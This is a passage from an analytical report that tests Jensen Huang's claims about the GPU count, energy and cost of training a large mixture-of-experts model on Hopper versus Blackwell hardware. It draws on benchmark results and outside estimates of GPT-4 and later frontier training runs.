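Huang's model was a mixture of experts, which usually trains less efficiently than a dense model like Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives several reasons. When experts are spread over several servers, moving tokens between them can take up to 60% of training time without special software. Small experts also mean small matrix multiplications, which leave much of the chip idle. Matrix multiplication takes up about 70% of running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so some GPUs have to wait for others to finish.

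Version 6.0 of MLPerf Training added a test of this kind, which pre-trains DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. MLCommons (2026) starts the test from a trained copy of the model because uneven routing at the start would have distorted about half of the measured time. The cloud company CoreWeave reached the target in 5.54 minutes with 2,048 GB300s and 2.02 minutes with 8,192. Four times as many GPUs gave only 2.7 times the speed (derived), though CoreWeave calls this near-linear. On a job like this, a cluster with a quarter of the GPUs would need less than four times as long, which favours smaller clusters like Huang's.

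Nvidia's own entries in that round used GB200 and GB300 racks, so they provide no Hopper time. Its Megatron Core report does compare the two generations on DeepSeek-V3, using FP8 on both. Each GPU sustained 368 TFLOPS in the test with 1,024 H100s and 1,048 TFLOPS, or 2.85 times as much, in the test with 256 GB200s. The table applies those speeds to Huang's run.

| DeepSeek-V3 speeds applied to Huang's run | H100 | GB200 |
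|---|---|---|
| Measured speed per GPU | 368 TFLOPS | 1,048 TFLOPS |
| Share of FP8 peak (derived) | 19% | 21% |
| GPUs for 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (derived) | 7,500 | 2,600 |
| GPUs for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (derived) | 10,500 | 3,700 |
| Huang's GPU count | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Energy at Huang's power per GPU (derived) | 30–42 GWh | 11–16 GWh |
| Huang's energy (derived from his power figures) | 32.4 GWh | 8.64 GWh |

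Huang's Hopper figures fall within the range, but his Blackwell figures are too low for either total. DeepSeek-V3 is probably harder to train efficiently than his model. It has 256 small experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, while GPT-4, according to a leaked description, has 16 large experts and sends each token to two. Both chips would probably run faster with larger experts. But Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly in these tests, which happens only approximately in real training.

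The comparison also suggests that the rack's fast links raised utilisation by less than Huang's ratio required. Utilisation on the GB200 was only about 1.13 times that on the H100 (derived: 2.85 ÷ 2.53), whereas a fourfold gain in the same format would require about 1.6 times. Nvidia's engineers say the links largely solved the communication problem, but the rack's CPUs then could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

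Later software removed much of that delay. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that DeepSeek-V3's speed on the GB300 had risen from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOPS per GPU in three months. The newer figure is 4.5 times the H100's 368 (derived), although it reflects newer software as well as a newer chip.

Nvidia tested the switch in number format on Qwen3-235B, another mixture-of-experts model. With 256 GPUs of each type, an H100 processed 2,132 tokens per second in BF16 and a GB200 processed 6,212 in FP8, or 2.9 times as many (derived). With both in BF16, the GB200 processed 2.4 times as many (derived). Switching the GB200 to FP8 therefore increased its advantage, but by much less than the peak speeds suggest, and the advantage remained below a factor of four.

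### From two hours to 90 days

The 121-minute Llama test used about 1,030 GPU-hours (derived: 512 × 121 ÷ 60), while Huang's Blackwell run would use 4.32 million. Over 90 days, a cluster of thousands of GPUs will have hardware failures, and each can stop the run until engineers or software restore it from a saved copy. MLPerf's runs are too short to measure that lost time. The speed-up would not change if both generations lost the same share of time, but it would fall from 3.2 to 2.9 if Blackwell lost 10% more of its running time (derived).

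In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72, and that even the most advanced labs and cloud companies could not do so. The software was immature, and the copper cabling that connects the GPUs within a rack remained unreliable even after extensive testing. Operators complained that the tools for diagnosing cabling faults were poor. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

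For large runs, Nvidia recommends leaving some GPUs in each rack out of a job, so that one failure does not put the whole rack out of action. Its 2,496-GPU entry in version 5.0 used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, so it occupied 39 racks containing 2,808 GPUs (derived). At the same ratio, Huang's 2,000 working GPUs would need 2,250 installed (derived), unless other jobs used the spare ones.

Developers have since trained major models on Blackwell. The Information's *How Nvidia and Big Customers Finally Conquered Blackwell ‘Challenges’* describes large customers that struggled with the chips' complexity for a year before using them at scale. Nvidia lists both Hopper and GB200 NVL72 systems among the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The clearest case is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) states that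 the company "co-designed" the model for GB200 NVL72 systems and trained it with them, and Nvidia says the training took place entirely on that hardware.

OpenAI's announcement shows that GB200 racks can support the training of a leading model, but it cannot confirm Huang's numbers because it gives no GPU count, duration or energy use. It also does not specify how much of the work was pre-training, the stage Huang's claim concerns, and how much was further training of an existing model.

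A few customers have reported speed-ups through Nvidia. In its June 2026 post, Nvidia says that the AI developer Cohere trained three times as fast on the GB200 NVL72, and that Thinking Machines Lab doubled its training and serving speeds on the GB300 compared with the previous generation. Both speed-ups are less than fourfold, even though Nvidia had an incentive to choose flattering examples.

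## Outside estimates of the energy and cost of real training runs

Leading developers rarely publish the electricity use or cost of a training run, so outside estimates are rough. But the estimates cover a whole run like the one Huang described, which the benchmark tests do not.

### The energy used by the original GPT-4

Most estimates for GPT-4 fall between 40 and 60 gigawatt-hours, for a run on 25,000 A100s. *Musings on LLMs* (Farrow, 2025) repeats the simplest calculation, from an article by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen. With eight A100s per server, the run needed 3,125 servers, each drawing up to 6.5 kilowatts. Over 90 days they would use 43.9 gigawatt-hours (derived: 3,125 × 6.5 kW × 2,160 hours), which Farrow rounds down to 43 and misprints as gigawatts. Minde, of the Swedish research institute RISE, assumes the same servers ran for 100 days and gets about 50 gigawatt-hours. Neither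 calculation includes cooling. Adding 20% for cooling would bring the 100-day figure to 58.5 gigawatt-hours (derived).

The number of GPUs and the duration come from the 2023 leak, as Farrow acknowledges, although Minde attributes them to OpenAI.

The most official estimate is in *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. It starts with the GPUs' combined rated power of 10 megawatts and raises this to 22 megawatts to include other equipment and cooling. Assuming the cluster averaged 84% of that power for about 14 weeks, it arrives at 42.4 gigawatt-hours. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) gives a lower total of 32.8 gigawatt-hours, with 27.4 for the servers and 5.4 for the building. In that estimate, the servers draw about 480 watts per GPU (derived: 27.4 GWh ÷ 57 million GPU-hours),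 compared with 813 in Farrow's calculation (derived: 6,500 ÷ 8).

| Estimate for GPT-4 on A100s | Energy | Multiple of Huang's Hopper figure, 32.4 GWh (derived) | Multiple of Huang's Blackwell figure, 8.64 GWh (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morand and colleagues | 32.8 GWh | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| IEA | 42.4 GWh | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Farrow, 90 days, no cooling | 43.9 GWh (derived) | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Minde, 100 days, no cooling | 50 GWh | 1.5 | 5.8 |
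| 100 days with 20% for cooling | 58.5 GWh (derived) | 1.8 | 6.8 |

These estimates are not independent. Morand and colleagues' 57 million GPU-hours, for example, is exactly 25,000 GPUs running for 95 days, the midpoint of the leaked range of training times. If the run used 20,000 A100s, as SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024, every estimate would fall by a fifth.

The higher estimates also assume that servers run at maximum power throughout. *Position* (2026), an article on the footprint of open-source models, puts actual draw at 60% to 80% of the rated maximum. Applying those percentages to the 90-day calculation and adding 20% for cooling gives 32 to 42 gigawatt-hours (derived), a range that includes both the scholarly estimate and the official one.

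Huang's Hopper figure of 32.4 gigawatt-hours is at the bottom of this range, so it implies little or no energy saving over the A100. That is surprising, because the IEA puts the H100's efficiency, in operations per watt, at 80% above the A100's, and the B200's at 60% above the H100's. At those ratios, a run that took 32 to 42 gigawatt-hours on A100s would take about 18 to 23 on Hopper and 11 to 15 on Blackwell (derived). Huang's Hopper figure is well above that estimate, and his Blackwell figure of 8.64 is below it. The ratios cover only the chips and leave out any gain from faster links or a lower-precision format, but such gains would not explain why his Hopper figure is so high.

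### What GPT-4 cost

Estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mainly because they measure different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford researchers, estimates that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. It puts the amortised cost at $40 million, which covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up.

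Their method starts from the price of the chips, servers and network, and assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear. The A100s were almost two years old when GPT-4's training began, so by this method hardware that cost $800 million was then worth about $460 million. A 95-day run would use up about 8% of that value, or $38 million (derived: 0.14 × ln 10 × 95 ÷ 365, where 0.14 is the yearly depreciation in powers of ten). Electricity roughly makes up the difference.

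Cottier and colleagues' 90% range for amortised costs runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 (derived). Their estimates from cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, since a cloud company charges for more than depreciation and electricity. For GPT-4, Minde multiplies 60 million GPU-hours by about $1 each and gets $60 million, 1.5 times the central amortised estimate (derived).

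The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the whole project takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, once experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning are included. On that basis, they put GPT-4's amortised hardware cost at $90 million for the whole project. Across the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost, and energy for 2% to 6%.

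*Report on Frontier Model Training* gives a much higher total of half a billion dollars for GPT-4. It works backwards from reports of spending, including leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022. These figures cover the whole company, so they probably include work that had little to do with GPT-4.

### Pricing Huang's two runs

SemiAnalysis's 2025 figures allow an estimate of the cost of Huang's two runs. Patel and Nishball assume that an H100 costs $1.42 an hour to own and operate, excluding a cloud company's profit margin. They put the GB200 NVL72 at about 1.6 times as much per GPU, or $2.27 an hour (derived). Their 2024 article on H100 clusters uses an electricity price of $0.078 per kilowatt-hour.

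| | Hopper | Blackwell | Hopper ÷ Blackwell (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours (derived from Huang's figures) | 17.28 million | 4.32 million | 4.0 |
| Cost of the run (derived: GPU-hours × hourly cost) | $24.5 million | $9.8 million | 2.5 |
| Electricity (derived: energy × $0.078) | $2.5 million | $0.7 million | 3.75 |
| Price of the whole cluster (derived) | $250 million | $108 million | 2.3 |

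The last row uses Patel and Nishball's prices for a large cloud company, which are $250,000 per eight-GPU H100 server and $3.9 million per 72-GPU rack. Both prices include networking and storage.

Huang's remark that cost and energy are "directly proportional" is roughly true for a given machine, because both rise with the hours it runs, but not between generations. In his comparison, energy falls 3.75-fold but cost only 2.5-fold, because a Blackwell GPU costs more. If cost had fallen as much as energy, the Blackwell run would have cost $6.5 million (derived: 24.5 ÷ 3.75).

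Electricity is also a small part of the total cost, at about 10% for the Hopper run and 7% for the Blackwell run (derived), assuming the hourly costs include it. Lower electricity costs account for $1.9 million of the $14.7 million saving (derived), and the rest comes from needing fewer GPU-hours.

The cost saving also depends on Blackwell's speed. A GB200 must be more than 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to save money. At the 2.85-fold speed-up that Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3 in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the Blackwell run would cost $13.8 million, and the H100 run would cost 1.8 times as much (derived: 2.85 ÷ 1.6). At the 2.2-fold speed-up from the Llama test with FP8 on both chips, the H100 run would cost 1.4 times as much as the Blackwell run (derived).

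These prices are from August 2025. Patel and Nishball note that H100 servers had become somewhat cheaper over the previous 18 months, so a buyer in March 2024 would have paid more for the Hopper cluster. The totals also leave out staff, training data, experiments, failed runs and time lost to hardware faults.

### Why Epoch AI's energy figures are lower

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million H100-hours, used 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million. That is 14 times the GPU-hours of Huang's Hopper run, which used the same generation of chips, but 9.6 times the energy (derived). The estimate works out to 1.26 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour (derived: 310 ÷ 246), compared with 1.875 in Huang's figures.

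Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI assumes that clusters average about three-quarters of their peak power. It multiplies the H100's 700 watts by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then reduces the result to that fraction. Without the reduction, its figure would be 1,705 watts per GPU (derived: 700 × 2.03 × 1.2), within 10% of Huang's. Huang therefore seems to have quoted the power that a cluster must have available, while Epoch AI estimates average use.

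Measurements support the lower average. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy*, Newkirk and colleagues found that eight-GPU H100 servers drew no more than 76% of their 10.2-kilowatt rating on average, even in demanding training jobs. At Epoch AI's rate, Huang's Hopper run would use 21.8 gigawatt-hours (derived: 17.28 million GPU-hours × 1.26 kilowatts), within the 18 to 23 that the IEA's efficiency ratios imply. Cutting his Blackwell figure by the same proportion would lower it from 8.64 gigawatt-hours to about 5.8 (derived: 8.64 × 21.8 ÷ 32.4) and leave the ratio between the two runs unchanged.

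### Runs before and after GPT-4.5

The table compares several later models with Huang's Hopper run, using a rental price of $2 an hour and Epoch AI's figure of 1.26 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour for each.

| Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour (derived) | Energy at 1.26 kWh (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.4 million (derived) | $2.75 million | 1.7 GWh |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million (derived) | $5.6 million | 3.5 GWh |
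| Huang's Hopper run | 17.28 million | $35 million | 22 GWh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26 million (derived) | $52 million | 33 GWh |
| GPT-4.5 | 86–396 million (derived) | $170–790 million | 110–500 GWh |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $490 million | 310 GWh |

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, states that the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100s. It also quotes a cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which at $2 per GPU-hour is 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The Llama figure combines Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 41% utilisation that Meta reached in BF16. Patel and Nishball's estimate for the same pre-training is lower, at $29.1 million, because they use a higher utilisation from their own tests and an hourly cost that excludes rental margin.

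DeepSeek-V3 was much cheaper to train than Llama mainly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 37 billion active parameters, compared with Llama's 405 billion, which reduces the arithmetic per token about elevenfold (derived).

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The low end of the range in the table is the product of the two low values, and the high end is the product of the two high values, so the range is wider than Epoch AI's actual uncertainty. Even the low end is five times the figure for Huang's Hopper run (derived).

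Epoch AI's other estimate for GPT-4.5, in its list of large models, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which does not fit the hardware estimate well. At 40% utilisation in BF16, the smallest cluster and shortest duration would deliver 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (derived from 86.4 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹²), almost twice as much. Epoch AI marks the lower figure as imprecise and says it has better evidence about the cluster and duration, so the hardware estimate is safer.

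Even disclosed GPU-hours can leave out much of a project's computing. *Olmo 3* notes that pre-training hours omit post-training and the repeated evaluation of intermediate versions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, gives about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs but 9 million for the whole project. The ratio of 4.5 (derived) is slightly above the top of Cottier and colleagues' range, although the logs are missing some training phases.

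The gap may be wider still at the largest companies. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and training at about $5 billion. The spending figures come from press reports about investor documents and include a projection for the last quarter. If GPT-4.5 had used the largest cluster for the longest duration at $3 an hour, the top of Epoch AI's price range, its final run would have cost $1.2 billion (derived), less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI attributes the rest of such spending to experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release.

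### Cheaper computing and more expensive models

A GPT-4-sized run became much cheaper after 2022, but developers moved to larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4 (derived). At the efficiency Huang claimed for Blackwell, a run that large would use 130 to 185 gigawatt-hours, four to six times the energy of his Hopper run, and cost $150 million to $210 million (derived). The low ends of these ranges assume his total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 1.8-trillion-parameter model, and the high ends assume the leaked total of 2.15 × 10²⁵.

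Huang's 15 megawatts was already small for a leading model when he spoke. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, on hardware with a capacity of about 35 megawatts. By March 2025, the IEA estimated that the largest run needed 154 megawatts and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The IEA report predates Grok 4, so the match with Epoch AI's figure for that model is a coincidence.

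Patel and Wong gave one reason for this growth in their July 2023 article on GPT-4. They argued that tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per run was trivial for the largest technology companies, and that the real constraint was finishing a run soon enough for researchers to learn from it. Such a company has reason to use a faster chip to train a larger model in the same time.

The trend data fit that account. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, even though hardware kept improving. Morand and colleagues found that training energy also rose exponentially over the past decade. They consider this consistent with a rebound effect, in which efficiency gains encourage developers to build larger models, although the correlation cannot prove that the gains caused the growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*,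 updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain per GPU would cover about ten months of growth (derived: ln 4 ÷ ln 5 × 12).

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month in 16-bit precision, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI reportedly needed for one. Lee expected another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be able to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

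Costs may have grown a little more slowly than Cottier and colleagues projected. They expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, using data to July 2026. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced about an 18-fold rise by then (derived as 2.4 to the power of 3.3). Poleg's chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI has been able to estimate, so a more expensive run could be missing.
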